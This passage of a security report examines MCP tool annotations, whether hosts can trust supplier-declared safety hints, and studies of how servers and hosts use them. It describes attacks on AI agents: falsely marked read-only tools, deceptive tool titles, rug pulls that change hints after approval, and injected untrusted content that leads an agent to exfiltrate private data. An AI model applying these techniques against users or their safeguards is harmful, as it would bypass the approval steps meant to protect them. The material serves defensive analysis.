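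Each call to `create_record` adds a row to a database. A tool that sends email would probably have the same hints, except that its `openWorldHint` would be true. A host that checks only `destructiveHint` would therefore treat emailing a customer the same way as adding a row.

`delete_file` is idempotent, like Profound's `delete_project_task`. But if another program saves a new file under the same name before an automatic retry, the retry deletes that file too.

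### What an omitted hint means

An omitted hint always counts as the more dangerous value. The host's developer must implement this rule, and the Python library makes it easy to get wrong. In its internal model of the July revision, an omitted hint has the value `None`, and the default of "true" for `destructiveHint` appears only in a comment. Python treats `None` as false in a condition, so a host that checks `if annotations.destructive_hint:` before showing a warning would show none for any tool that omits the hint.

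The opposite mistake is to apply the default but ignore `readOnlyHint`. The host would then warn users that `web_search` may destroy data, because the supplier of a read-only tool has no reason to set `destructiveHint`. A host should check `readOnlyHint` first. If it is not true, the host should treat the tool as destructive unless the supplier explicitly set `destructiveHint` to false.

### The dispute over a flag nobody can trust

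Basil Hosmer of Anthropic wrote the proposal that added the hints, according to Dumbris. In review comments quoted by the Model Context Protocol Blog, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, said the information would be very useful if clients could trust it. But he wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". (The client is the part of the host that talks to a server.) Hosmer went further, arguing that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even `title`, and especially those that describe how a tool operates.

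The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let clients rely on hints more heavily when they have reason to trust the server. The specification now says that clients "MUST" consider annotations untrusted unless they come from trusted servers.

Other official texts differ on how far clients may rely on annotations. The schema says clients should "never make tool use decisions" based on annotations from untrusted servers, which is close to Hosmer's position. The 2025 documentation warned only against making security-critical decisions based *solely* on annotations. Suppose a host skips a prompt because an unknown server marked a tool read-only and the tool's name begins with "get". The developer could defend this under the 2025 wording but not under the schema.

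The host also has to decide which servers to trust, and most hosts trust a server once it is installed. Installation is weak evidence that a server is trustworthy, because someone who installs it to try it out has not checked its flags.

Hosmer was probably right about `title`, though the maintainers now disagree. They think it is useful even from an untrusted server, because the worst outcome is a bad display name. But under the Model Context Protocol's schema reference, hosts should prefer a tool's title to its name, so an attacker could give a deletion tool the title "View file". The user would then see that title in the confirmation prompt and approve the deletion. The prompt protects the user only if it also shows the tool's real name and arguments.

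### Why only a declaration of safety needs trust

Spahr-Summers's question has a fairly precise answer if the host honours the defaults:

1. If a supplier omits the hints, the host assumes that the tool is dangerous in all four respects.
2. A supplier who declares danger therefore doesn't change what the host does.
3. Only four values change it: `readOnlyHint: true`, `destructiveHint: false`, `idempotentHint: true` and `openWorldHint: false`. Each allows the host to drop a precaution, such as a confirmation prompt, a warning, a refusal to retry or a closer look at the tool's output.
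4. A host is justified in dropping a precaution only if it has a reason to believe the value.
5. The value is not a reason to believe itself, because a dishonest or careless supplier can send it as easily as an honest one.

It follows that hints from an unknown server cannot justify dropping a check.

A read-only flag from an unknown server can be a slightly bad sign. Suppose a host can choose from 100 tools on unknown servers, and one belongs to an attacker, who marks it read-only to avoid a prompt. Of the 99 honest tools, 59 are marked read-only. A randomly chosen tool then has a one in 100 chance of being the attacker's, which rises to one in 60 if the tool is marked read-only. If the host calls these tools equally often and the attacker's tool does damage every time, one in 60 calls to tools marked read-only is harmful. A ten-second prompt that prevents a four-hour loss saves time overall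 if more than one call in 1,440 is harmful, so asking is well worthwhile.

The flag still reduces the risk of accidents, since an honest developer who marks a tool read-only is usually right. The hints are more useful to a host that only needs to guard against accidents. But a host can't determine from the flags which developers are honest.

The second step is the weakest. Many hosts don't honour the defaults, and if a host runs unannotated tools without asking, a supplier's declaration of danger may be the only reason the user sees a prompt. An explicit warning is useful even to a host that honours the defaults, because an unannotated tool may well be harmless, whereas a supplier who wrote `destructiveHint: true` has presumably thought about it and gains little by exaggerating.

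So an unknown server's hints can make the host stricter, but should never make it more lenient. An attacker could still mark every tool as destructive to tire the user out with prompts, but omitting the hints has the same effect on a host that honours the defaults.

### What the hints are still good for

The maintainers' main reply is graduated trust, in which a host applies different rules to different suppliers. This is a good use of hints for a company's own servers, but the maintainers are accepting the argument above, because the trust comes from what the company knows about the supplier. With the hints, a company whose internal server offers 40 tools doesn't have to list the harmless ones by hand in every host its staff use.

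An honest supplier can still make mistakes, as Profound did with its flag on `update_project_task`. A company should probably check the safe flags on its most powerful tools even if a colleague wrote them.

Hints can also improve the prompt when the host is going to ask the user for approval anyway. "This tool can permanently delete data" is more useful than a bare tool name. A wrong hint does less damage here because the user still has to approve the call, but a user who reads "read-only" is less likely to notice that the call will delete something. A host should therefore include warnings from an unknown server and leave out its reassurances.

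The maintainers also suggest using hints as one input to a policy engine, a program that applies a company's rules to each call. A rule might require approval for destructive tools, or block open-world tools once a session has accessed private data. The Model Context Protocol Blog argues that the hints don't have to be perfectly trustworthy if the engine checks them against other signals.

Whether this works depends on whether the engine uses the hint to skip a prompt or to require one. Suppose a database server marks its `run_report` tool read-only and connects with a login that can't write. The engine can skip the prompt, but the login alone would justify that. If the login can write and the engine skips the prompt because of the hint, it relies on the supplier as much as a host with no policy engine does. The engine could instead treat the mismatch as a reason to prompt the user, since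 a read-only tool has no obvious need for a login that can write.

### Why one approval is not enough

A user who approves a server approves its tools as they are that day, but the Model Context Protocol specification allows the list of tools to change. A server that has announced support for change notifications should send one when the list changes. Under the July 2026 revision, a host receives these notifications only if it opens a stream and asks for them.

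Each list also carries a `ttlMs` value, which sets how long the host can treat the list as fresh. The specification's example uses 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes. If an honest supplier discovers that a tool marked read-only deletes records, and corrects the hint, a host that relies on the stored list may still run the tool without asking until the five minutes are up.

A dishonest supplier can use the same mechanism deliberately. Suppose a user installs a note-taking server:

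1. On the first day, the server marks its `sync_notes` tool as destructive. The host asks before every call, and the user comes to trust the server.
2. A month later, the server's operator changes the hints to `readOnlyHint: true`.
3. The host fetches the new list, applies the new hint and stops asking.
4. The operator changes the code so that `sync_notes` deletes notes.

People call this kind of switch a "rug pull". A host can catch the change in step 2 by storing the tool definitions the user approved and comparing each new list with them. Dumbris, who develops a proxy that sits between agents and MCP servers, suggests that such a proxy could flag changed annotations as suspicious. Sharif's Internet-Draft, a type of proposal that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, covers signing tool definitions, pinning them to an approved version and detecting rug pulls.

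Not every change is suspicious. The tool list may depend on the permissions the user has granted, so new tools may appear because the user has just given the server wider access. A sensible rule is to apply a hint at once if it has become more cautious, and to ask the user again if it has become less cautious or the tool is new.

None of this helps if the operator skips steps 1 and 2. The operator can mark `sync_notes` read-only from the start, have it only read notes for a month, and then replace the code. The list stays the same, so a comparison finds nothing. A signature shows who published a definition and that nobody has altered it since, but not what the tool does. If the server runs on the user's own machine, the user can at least refuse to update the program. If it runs on the supplier's machines, the user can't prevent the code from changing.

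### Risks that depend on several tools

Many of the proposals for new hints concern a risk that comes from combining tools. In June 2025, Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out. An attacker who controls the untrusted content can instruct an agent with all three to send them the private data.

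According to the Model Context Protocol Blog, a tool like `search_emails` is neither safe nor dangerous by itself, because the risk depends on the other tools in the session. Researchers have demonstrated this by combining a malicious Google Calendar event description with an MCP server that reads calendars and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. The calendar server could truthfully mark its tool read-only.

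`openWorldHint` can help a host notice untrusted content and tools that communicate with the outside world, but no current hint identifies private data.

SEP-1913, a Specification Enhancement Proposal, would have the server label each result as well as describe the tool. Labels could mark a result as private, sensitive or showing signs of malicious activity, for example. The server could also label individual items, such as one confidential file in a list of search results. The host would pass the labels along with later requests. GitHub and OpenAI wrote the proposal together after running into gaps while using MCP in their own products.

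Suppose an agent searches a user's email, and the server labels the results private. The agent then reads a web page, which counts as untrusted content. When the agent tries to send a message to an outside address, the host can block the message or ask the user, because the session already contains both private data and untrusted text.

According to Dumbris, sensitivity under SEP-1913 can rise during a session but never fall, and once any result sets a yes-or-no label to true, it stays true. This is a good design because labels from an unknown server can only make the host stricter. But a malicious server can leave the labels out, so a missing label doesn't indicate whether a result is safe.

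A trial version exists in Python. kapil8811's contribution to the Interest Group's experimental repository, *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, includes an example server for a medical clinic with eight annotated tools and a demonstration that prevents leaks between several agents.

Dumbris describes three simpler hints that people have proposed. `sensitiveHint` would mark tools that return sensitive data. `egressHint` would mark tools that can send data out, which would distinguish a web search from sending an email. `reversibleHint` would distinguish moving a file to the trash from deleting it permanently. The first two are warnings, so a host could act on them without trusting the supplier, but `reversibleHint: true` is a reassurance, so a host could rely on it only if it trusted the supplier.

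### Hints for a single call

A hint has to cover every call a tool accepts, so it can be too broad for a tool that does several things. *SEP-1862* (2025) gives the example of a `manage_files` tool that can both read and delete. Its supplier has to mark it destructive, so users see a warning even when the agent calls it only to read a file.

Morrow proposes a new request, `tools/resolve`, that the host would send before a call. It would contain the tool's name and the intended arguments, and the server would return the tool's definition with hints for that operation. For `manage_files` with the action `read`, the server would return `readOnlyHint: true`. Profound could do the same for a call to `archive_project` with `preview` set to true, since that call changes nothing.

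`tools/resolve` returns only another description, whereas a Kubernetes dry run processes the actual request. The server can still describe a call as read-only and then delete files when it receives the call.

Morrow says the ordinary hints are meant to represent the worst case. If suppliers follow that rule, the answer from `tools/resolve` can only be as reassuring as those hints or more so, and every answer that changes the host's behaviour is a declaration of safety. The proposal would therefore help only with trusted servers. It could help a lot there, since users would see far fewer needless prompts and probably read the remaining ones more carefully.

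Reviewers have also raised practical problems. The first version of the proposal returned only new annotations. One reviewer worried that MCP would end up with several separate checks before each call, so Morrow changed the proposal to return the whole tool definition. Another reviewer pointed out that the server could then return a different argument schema, which might invalidate the arguments the host had just sent.

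### The "hint or contract" test

The maintainers founded a Tool Annotations Interest Group to consider such proposals together. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, names Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI as the group's facilitators. Members also come from Microsoft, Cloudflare and the retailer Nordstrom. The group can only make recommendations, and changes to the specification go through the usual process.

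The Model Context Protocol Blog offered the group five questions to ask about any new annotation:

- What would a client do differently? Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, had raised this about an early draft of another proposal because he couldn't see how a client would behave differently.
- Does the annotation need trust to be useful?
- Could a supplier put the information in `_meta`, an existing field for custom data? This is enough if the same organisation runs the server and the host.
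- Does it help a client to reason about combinations of tools?
- Is it a hint or a contract? If the annotation is valuable only when true, it is a contract, and the maintainers want something that can enforce it.

`readOnlyHint` would probably fail the last test if someone proposed it today. Its main use is to let a host skip a confirmation prompt, which helps only if the tool really is read-only, and the maintainers themselves say the hint isn't actionable from an untrusted server. Their best defence would be that hints work well when they remain useful even if some servers get them wrong. That holds when a mistake deletes a file that is easy to restore, but not when it deletes a customer database. Whether the hint passes therefore depends as much on the possible loss as on the annotation.

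`egressHint` does better. If a few suppliers forget to set it, the host misses some warnings but is no worse off than now, as long as it doesn't treat a missing hint as a sign of safety.

### Where the proposals stand

The blog listed five open proposals in March 2026, and the April charter put the total at six. The charter placed four drafts on the group's agenda, including SEP-1862 and SEP-1913. The July revision adopted none of them, and its only changes affecting the hints concerned how hosts store tool lists and learn about updates.

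In late November, Model Context Protocol still listed the group's main questions as open, including whether to add hints that change from call to call, whether to allow annotations on responses, and whether a few well-defined hints would be better than a larger vocabulary.

The maintainers had planned the next revision for December 2026 but moved the target to 30 March 2027 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to Model Context Protocol Blog's *Posts* (2026), every proposal in a release must be final and merged two and a half months beforehand, which means mid-January for the March release. Proposals that miss the deadline wait for a later release, and the next is due on 28 September 2027. Until then, a host has only the four hints from March 2025 and whatever information it has about the server that sent them.

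## What MCP servers declare and how often it is true

MCP's hints help a host only if suppliers set them and get them right. Two studies from September 2026 counted how often suppliers set them. Nobody seems to have checked on the same scale whether the values are correct, but several studies have compared suppliers' tool descriptions with the code.

### A census of remote servers

For *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot of the official MCP registry, a public list of servers, on 27 July 2026. It listed 18,688 servers, of which 9,234 had a remote address, meaning that they run on their supplier's machines and hosts reach them over HTTP. Trofimov and Novikov sent each remote server a `tools/list` request without logging in. About half, 4,838, returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools, and nearly all the others failed to connect. They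 did not call any of the tools, so the census covers what suppliers declare, not whether it is true.

Suppliers set at least one hint on 74.0% of the tools and all four on 61.7%. One publisher, listed as `io.github.pipeworx-io`, raises both figures because it accounts for 1,274 of the servers and 45% of the tools, and it set all four hints on every one of its tools. Among the other publishers' tools, 52.8% have at least one hint and 30.3% have all four.

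The publisher apparently used a template for its annotations. One combination of values (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent, open-world) appears on 39.9% of all tools, but on only 7.3% when the publisher's tools are excluded. The non-destructive and idempotent values are meaningless here because the tools are read-only.

Few tools meaningfully declare whether they are destructive. Suppliers set `destructiveHint` on 65.8% of tools, but most of those tools are also marked read-only, so the hint doesn't apply. Only 12.9% of tools have a `destructiveHint` that applies, and 3.1% (about 3,000 tools) have one that declares the tool destructive. Excluding the largest publisher barely changes these figures (11.7% and 3.2%).

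Another 26.0% of the tools have no annotations, and a host that follows the defaults must treat them all as destructive. Such a host would therefore warn about eight unannotated tools for each tool that a supplier has declared destructive.

The 3.1% also looks low compared with what agents do. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's analysis of 177,436 published tools, in which tools that directly modify something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026. Usage is a different measure from the number of tools on offer, and many of these tools may only add things. Even so, little of this activity is reflected in the hints.

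### A random draw of local servers

A local server is a program that the user downloads and runs on their own machine. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) studied local servers published on npm, the main package registry for JavaScript. Afsar drew 400 of the 7,258 candidates at random and tried to start each one once, without supplying credentials or trying to fix failures. Of the 400, 195 ran, 150 never started properly, 53 needed credentials and two packages were unavailable.

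The 195 servers offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations. Afsar had also run the same test on 24 hand-picked servers, mostly reference servers and popular ones, where 41.5% of tools had none. The hand-picked set is too small to measure the gap precisely, but the direction makes sense, since developers of well-known servers are more likely to have read the specification closely. Anyone who samples popular servers will probably overestimate how many tools have annotations.

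Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 had hints on every tool and 122 had hints on none. Afsar calculates that partly annotated servers probably make up less than 1.53% of the population. An earlier run found four among 214, or 1.9%, so the true share may be slightly higher. If a tool has no hints, its developer probably never used them, rather than considering that tool and being unable to decide, so a host can learn almost nothing about the tool from the omission.

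Developers who use hints usually vary them across tools. In the remote census, 76.7% of the servers with several tools and at least one hint used more than one combination of values. But in the typical annotated server, a single combination covers about four-fifths of the tools.

Afsar also checked the argument schemas, which are compulsory, and found no fatal errors in any of the 2,766 tools. A developer soon finds out about a broken schema because it stops the tool from working, but a missing or wrong hint causes no failure that the developer would notice.

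### Why the two counts differ

| | Remote servers | Remote servers without the largest publisher | Local npm servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers that returned tools | 4,838 | 3,564 | 194 |
| Tools | 98,291 | 54,064 | 2,766 |
| Tools with no annotations | 26.0% | 47.2% | 58.8% |

The two studies sampled different kinds of server. Trofimov and Novikov left out servers with no remote address, because testing those would have meant running unknown code. Afsar's program could only start servers locally. About 5% of the servers in the registry come in both remote and local forms, so a few may appear in both studies.

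The one large publisher accounts for about two-thirds of the gap. Without it, the remote figure rises to 47.2%. Some of the remaining 11.6 points may be due to chance, because Afsar's figure is based on fewer than 200 servers and all the tools on a server have the same result.

Suppliers of remote servers may also have a reason to annotate that local developers lack. *MCP submission still blocked* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, quotes an error from OpenAI's submission form for MCP servers. The form requires `readOnlyHint`, `openWorldHint` and `destructiveHint` to be true or false on each tool. Like the current version of Kubernetes' `sideEffects` field, it requires a declaration, but unlike that field it accepts the cautious answer. The error concerns only whether the values are present. The sample tool in the thread had all three set to false, and a developer in a hurry could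 paste the same three lines into 40 tools.

Afsar reports that servers available only remotely rose from 42.6% of the registry on 14 July to 49.7% on 22 August, while the kind of server Afsar tested fell from 35.1% to 30.7%.

### What a fully annotated tool still leaves out

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* uses a lost reply to show what the four hints can't express, even when a supplier sets them all correctly. Suppose an agent calls a tool named `pay_invoice` and the reply never arrives. As with a lost reply to a POST, calling the tool again risks paying twice, and not calling it again risks leaving the invoice unpaid. The agent's software could also request a refund, but the payment may never have happened.

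An idempotency key would make the second call safe, but MCP has no standard field for one. A supplier whose tool accepts a key can declare this only in the argument schema, and the host would have to know what to look for there.

The hints also cannot point to a status query, a request that would show whether the first payment went through. The November 2025 revision of MCP added experimental "tasks", in which the server returns a handle that the host can use to check progress. If the connection drops before the handle arrives, the host still doesn't know whether the payment went through.

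A supplier also can't declare how to undo an operation. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent with a €1,500 travel budget that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both calls succeed and the total is over budget, so the agent cancels the hotel. But the flight is non-refundable, so the user has paid €900 for a trip that isn't happening. `destructiveHint: false` would arguably be correct for both booking tools, since each only adds a booking. The proposed `reversibleHint` could have distinguished the flight from the hotel, but a yes-or-no value couldn't specify which tool cancels a booking or what cancelling costs.

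A tool's developer can't control or declare how other people will respond to its effects. The developer of `send_offer` can declare that it sends offers, but if an agent sends a purchase offer and withdraws it an hour later, the seller may already have turned another buyer away. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the only protection is to control who sees the effect before it is final.

### Comparing descriptions with code

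Neither census tested the hints, so the best evidence on accuracy comes from studies of the descriptions. Shi and colleagues extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers and compared the text given to a model, including each tool's name and argument schema, with the code that runs.

The program DCIChecker prompts a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) twice for each pair of description and code, once to ask whether the two are consistent and once to ask whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, DCIChecker gives the model both sets of reasons and prompts it to decide.

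The results depend heavily on how the question is worded. On 400 hand-labelled pairs, the model found only 47% of the mismatches when asked to confirm consistency. When asked to look for inconsistency, it found all of them, but about one in five of the pairs it flagged was not a mismatch. With both questions and the tie-breaker, it found 97% of the mismatches, and 96% of the pairs it flagged were mismatches.

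DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93% of the total. Excluding the 2,170 tools with no description to check, the rate was 11.20%. About a third of the servers have at least one flagged tool, but 183 servers, 8% of all servers, account for 60% of the flagged tools.

Most of these mismatches would not mislead a safeguard. In 35.4% of cases, the main fault is that the description promises something the code doesn't do, which wastes time but changes nothing. Undeclared side effects are the main fault in 24.8%, or about 470 tools, which is 2.8% of those with a description. The true figure must be higher, because Shi and colleagues counted each tool under only one fault. For example, a tool described as "Execute SQL queries safely on the salaries database" runs any SQL command it receives and saves the result, and they list it as both an overclaim and an undeclared change.

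Other tools in the sample do more than their descriptions state. One is described as converting a "local PDF file" to text, but it uploads the file to an outside service. A developer who believed that description would probably also set `openWorldHint: false`, and a host would then have no warning that a confidential document was about to leave the machine. Another is described as saving generated code to a file, but it also makes the file executable.

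The 97% detection rate is too high for the full set. People labelled 400 pairs, 200 that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed, and found five missed mismatches among those it had passed. If it missed mismatches at the same rate across all of the roughly 15,100 tools it passed, it missed about 380. Its detection rate would then be nearer 83%, and the true share of mismatched tools nearer 13%.

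### An earlier study of whole servers

A few months earlier, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied 10,240 servers in *Don't believe everything you read*. Their program, MCPDiff, follows the function calls in a server's code and uses a language model to summarise what the code does. It then measures how much of this appears in the server's README and manifest. These documents matched the code fully for 5,303 servers and by at least 80% for another 3,544. The remaining 1,393 (13.6%) matched by less than 80%, including 314 below 40%.

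This figure is not good confirmation of Shi and colleagues' result, because the two measure different things. MCPDiff grades servers rather than tools, and the comparable figure from Shi and colleagues is 35%. It also ignores features that the text promises but the code lacks, the most common fault in the later study. A model choosing a tool reads the tool's own description, not the README.

One of the servers that Li and colleagues examined, `zerops-mcp`, comes close to a false read-only declaration. Its documentation describes read-only access to GitHub, but its code includes a function called `updateUser` that modifies user information. Another server, `longport-mcp`, gives access to a stockbroker's services, but its documentation leaves out the functions that place and cancel orders. That omission is serious for someone deciding whether to install the server, but it matters less to a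 host deciding on a single call, provided the server lists `submit_order` under that name.

Popularity is also a poor guide to whether a server's text matches its code. The text fully matched the code for 53.5% of servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars, but for only 29.1% of the 86 servers with 1,000 to 9,999 stars. Popular servers probably do more, which leaves more to document. The worst mismatches, though, became rarer as popularity rose.

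### Testing the hints themselves

Both studies compare tool descriptions with code, and neither looks at the annotation fields. A tool with a poor description can still have correct hints, and most of the overclaiming tools could be like this. Hints can also be wrong when the description is accurate. For example, a description may say that a tool overwrites a file while `destructiveHint` is false because the developer copied the value from another tool.

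*When Neither Side Confirms* comes closest to a direct test. It judged from the code which tools were destructive and found that roughly 5% of them had a hint declaring them read-only or non-destructive. The figure rose to at least 10.6% when the count included destructive tools that the automatic search had missed. Some of these hints may be correct under the protocol's own wording, because the study counts sending and paying as destructive.

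The figure that matters for a safeguard is the reverse one, the share of tools declared safe that are destructive. In 40 repositories that the same researchers went through in full, 319 of 1,519 tools (about one in five) were destructive. If suppliers declare 5% of these safe, about 1% of all tools are destructive but declared safe. According to the remote census, suppliers other than the largest publisher declare at most half of their tools safe. On these figures, at least one in 50 tools declared safe would be destructive.

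This rough estimate combines two different sets of servers, but it would have to be badly wrong to change the decision. Even if only one in ten calls to such a tool did damage, one in 500 calls to "safe" tools would be harmful. That is about three times the rate of one in 1,440 at which a ten-second prompt becomes worthwhile.

Nobody appears to have published a study that calls a large sample of tools and compares the changes each one makes against all four hints. Such a study would be difficult because the researchers would need a working account with every service behind the tools and would have to find the arguments that do the most damage.

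### Wrong labels on real servers

*The MCP Security Crisis*, by Akav Labs, gives examples of false hints found in official servers from well-known companies. The firm's staff scanned the code automatically, reviewed each result by hand and then tested it on a running copy of the server. They dropped one promising finding because they couldn't reproduce it.

The clearest case is a server for Redis, an in-memory database. Its developer marked a tool for running Redis commands as read-only, but the tool accepted `FLUSHALL`, which erases the entire database, and `EVAL`, which runs any script the caller supplies. The declaration fails the containment test because the tool takes a whole command as its argument. A developer who tried it only with commands that fetch data would not have noticed the problem.

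Some servers offer a read-only mode instead of a hint on each tool. Akav Labs found several that blocked a list of known write commands and let everything else through. On a server for the MongoDB database, the filter blocked the two operations that write results to the database but not the ones that run JavaScript inside it. Akav Labs recommends listing the permitted commands and refusing the rest, which is safer because a forgotten command then causes a needless refusal rather than data loss.

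In another of Akav's examples, the developer had marked every write operation as destructive except the one that creates executable code. Akav calls this a mislabel and advises marking any tool that creates, modifies or deletes data as destructive. But the protocol's wording treats a tool that only creates something as additive, so `destructiveHint: false` may be accurate. Letting an agent create executable code without asking is still dangerous, but the fault lies more with the hint's narrow definition than with the developer.

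Akav's account warrants some caution. The company sells AgentSentry, a gateway that applies rules to agents' tool calls, so it gains if readers distrust the hints. It named no vendors, and it reported "multiple instances" without stating how many tools it had examined, so its examples can't show how common wrong labels are. It promised to publish technical details, including vendors' names, from July 2026, but no such advisories seem to have appeared. The Redis example is still plausible, because nothing in MCP would have prevented it and the salaries tool that Shi and colleagues found has the same flaw.

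### Whether a scanner can certify a declaration

If suppliers can't vouch for their own hints, a host might rely on a scanner, a program that examines a server for security problems. Several companies offer scanners for MCP servers. The host could then require a server to pass a scan before skipping the prompt for tools the server declares read-only.

In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 different servers in a dataset called MCPZoo and got more than 37,000 of them running well enough to test. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky. The researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand and found that fewer than half were correct. Different scanners also gave inconsistent results for the same servers. A host that required a clean scan would have to reject nearly every server, mostly because of incorrect alerts.

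The scanners' accuracy depends on what they look for. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, built a scanner that searches code for suspicious patterns, ran it on 14,353 servers and labelled a sample of its findings by hand. Its reports of dependencies with no fixed version, which can be seen in a single line, were correct 93% of the time. Its reports that a tool might pass unsafe input to a command were correct only 17% of the time, because that depends on what the rest of the program does with the input. One person did all the labelling, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern is what you would expect. Checking whether a tool is really read-only is also hard, because it too depends on the rest of the program.

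Language models do better than fixed patterns but still disagree. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an agent based on Google's Gemini flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities in MCP servers, and a second Gemini agent removed the obvious mistakes, leaving just over 15,000. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then reviewed 2,287 of these and accepted only 438. Commercial scanners also disagree about agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. In *After the Party* (2026), three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they had all examined.

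Scanners also miss problems, which matters more for a certificate than false alarms do. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports a test of Cisco's scanner, which examined only the list of tools that a server sends to the host. It flagged 15.9% of the server sessions that researchers had tampered with and 16.3% of the clean ones, so its verdicts did not distinguish the two. It could not have detected a change to the code alone, because the list would stay the same. An alternative that monitored the agent's system calls flagged every session under its standard rules, whether tampered with or not.

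A scanner has to read the code to test a declaration, and DCIChecker is the best example of one that does. Of the 200 tools it had passed, 195 had accurate descriptions. A host that allowed all 200 would still have a mismatch in about one tool in 40, though only some of those would involve a side effect. Other scanners did far worse on the 197 mismatched tools in the full test set. Snyk's Agent Scan found 50 and MCP-Shield found 21. The comparison is unfair because those scanners look for other problems and because DCIChecker had picked out 192 of the 197.

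The error rate would probably be higher against an attacker, who can run the checker and rewrite the code until it passes. DCIChecker follows calls only three levels deep and only within the project, so it might miss a deletion hidden in an outside package. For code that an honest supplier wrote carelessly, a pass is useful evidence, and it comes from someone other than the supplier.

A passed scan also applies to only one version of the code. The official registry stores no tool definitions, so a host can't tell from it whether a server's tools have changed since the scan. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 51.1% had changed their advertised description, packages or addresses. In 370 cases, the server kept its name while its remote address moved to a different host. A company can make sure a scan covers the code it runs by downloading the code, scanning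 that copy and running the same copy on its own machines, but this isn't possible with a remote server.

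## What AI applications do with the declarations

Even a correct hint protects a user only if the host reads it before sending the call, and most hosts don't. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao et al.) examines the code of 41 open-source hosts and 1,000 MCP server repositories to determine, for each pairing of host and destructive tool, whether a user would get the chance to stop the call.

### Two places to ask the user

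The host can prompt the user before it sends a call. The server can also prompt the user through an MCP feature called elicitation, in which the server sends a question and the host displays it. If the host doesn't support elicitation, the server has to either run the call without asking or refuse it, and the specification doesn't prescribe which. The server also can't detect whether the host has already prompted the user.

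To find out what servers do, Yao and colleagues took the 200 most-starred suitable repositories in the official registry and 800 others at random. A program extracted the tools and flagged those that looked destructive, for example because their names contained a verb like "delete" or "send". Two language models from different companies labelled 366 of the flagged tools, and a third settled their disagreements. They classified 269 as destructive. The estimates below also allow for destructive tools the program missed.

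| What the server does before a destructive call | Share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and the supplier set no destructive hint | 70% |
| Nothing, but the supplier set `destructiveHint: true` | 20% |
| Requires a flag or token that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| Asks the user through the host, but goes ahead if the host can't ask | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

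So an estimated 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% interval 82–95%). The split between the first two rows is much less certain, because it depends on a few repositories with many tools. When two people checked 60 labels without seeing the models' answers, they agreed on the type of confirmation for 58. They were stricter about what counts as destructive, and excluded some reversible actions such as renaming a project.

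Elicitation is rare, and most servers that use it fail open. By default, 168 tools in 19 repositories use it before a destructive action. If the host can't relay the question to the user, 30 of them run anyway, 100 accept a flag from the model in place of the user's answer, and 38 refuse. The developer of a server for the mapping program QGIS turned its confirmation off by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". The developer had as little evidence for relying on hosts as hosts have for relying on suppliers' hints.

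### What hosts do by default

The 41 hosts consist of 25 applications, such as coding agents and chat programs, and 16 software development kits (SDKs), which are libraries for building agents. An AI coding agent traced what happens to an ordinary MCP tool call in a fresh installation of each. A second agent, from another vendor, independently traced 20 of the hosts and got the same results.

Thirty-two hosts have no approval step by default: all 16 SDKs and 16 of the applications, among them Cline, Goose, LibreChat and n8n. Seven hosts ask the user for approval: VS Code, Gemini CLI, Zed, Crush, Continue, Jan and Kimi Code CLI. In Qwen Code, which began as a copy of Gemini CLI, a language model decides instead of the user. Only Codex CLI uses the annotations to decide.

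A destructive hint changed nothing in 39 of the 41 hosts. Seven of these prompt the user with or without the hint. In principle, an honest warning could help a user whose host normally runs tools without asking, but the other 32 hosts ignore the hint.

Hints that a tool is safe have more effect. VS Code skips its prompt for tools marked read-only. Codex CLI does so for tools marked both read-only and non-destructive, and for tools marked both non-destructive and closed-world. Both hosts therefore use hints mainly to drop a precaution, which is the use that requires trusting the supplier.

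Codex CLI's rule is otherwise sensible. It asks the user before running a tool with no annotations, as the protocol's defaults imply it should. It also asks before running a tool that sends email if the supplier marks it open-world, even if the tool is accurately marked non-destructive. But a developer who copied the sample hints from the thread about OpenAI's submission form, which are all set to false, would have declared every tool non-destructive and closed-world, and Codex CLI would run them all without asking.

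The SDKs leave approval to the developers who build applications with them. Seven offer an approval option that is off by default, five let a developer run code before each call, and four offer neither. This is defensible because a library may run with no user present, but it adds another developer who can assume that someone else will ask for approval.

Application developers often don't add an approval step either. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed and colleagues examined 1,723 open-source applications on GitHub, about two-thirds of them assistants for end users. Only 37.2% contain a step that blocks a tool call until the user approves it. 77.2% let the user switch servers or tools on and off, but with that control alone, an enabled tool runs whenever the model requests it. One application in five has neither control. NextChat, for example, passes the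 model's request straight to the tool and writes a log entry, whereas ChatMCP shows a dialog the user has to answer.

Of the 25 applications that Yao and colleagues traced, eight (32%) ask for approval by default under a fixed rule. This share isn't directly comparable to the 37.2% from Majeed and colleagues, who used a language model to determine whether an approval step exists anywhere in the code, even if it is off by default. By that looser standard, at least 11 of the 25 would probably count, because LobeHub, Cherry Studio and Kilo Code also have approval checks, though narrow ones that miss an ordinary deletion. The share of all open-source applications that ask by default is therefore probably below 37.2%.

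### A deletion planted in a list of notes

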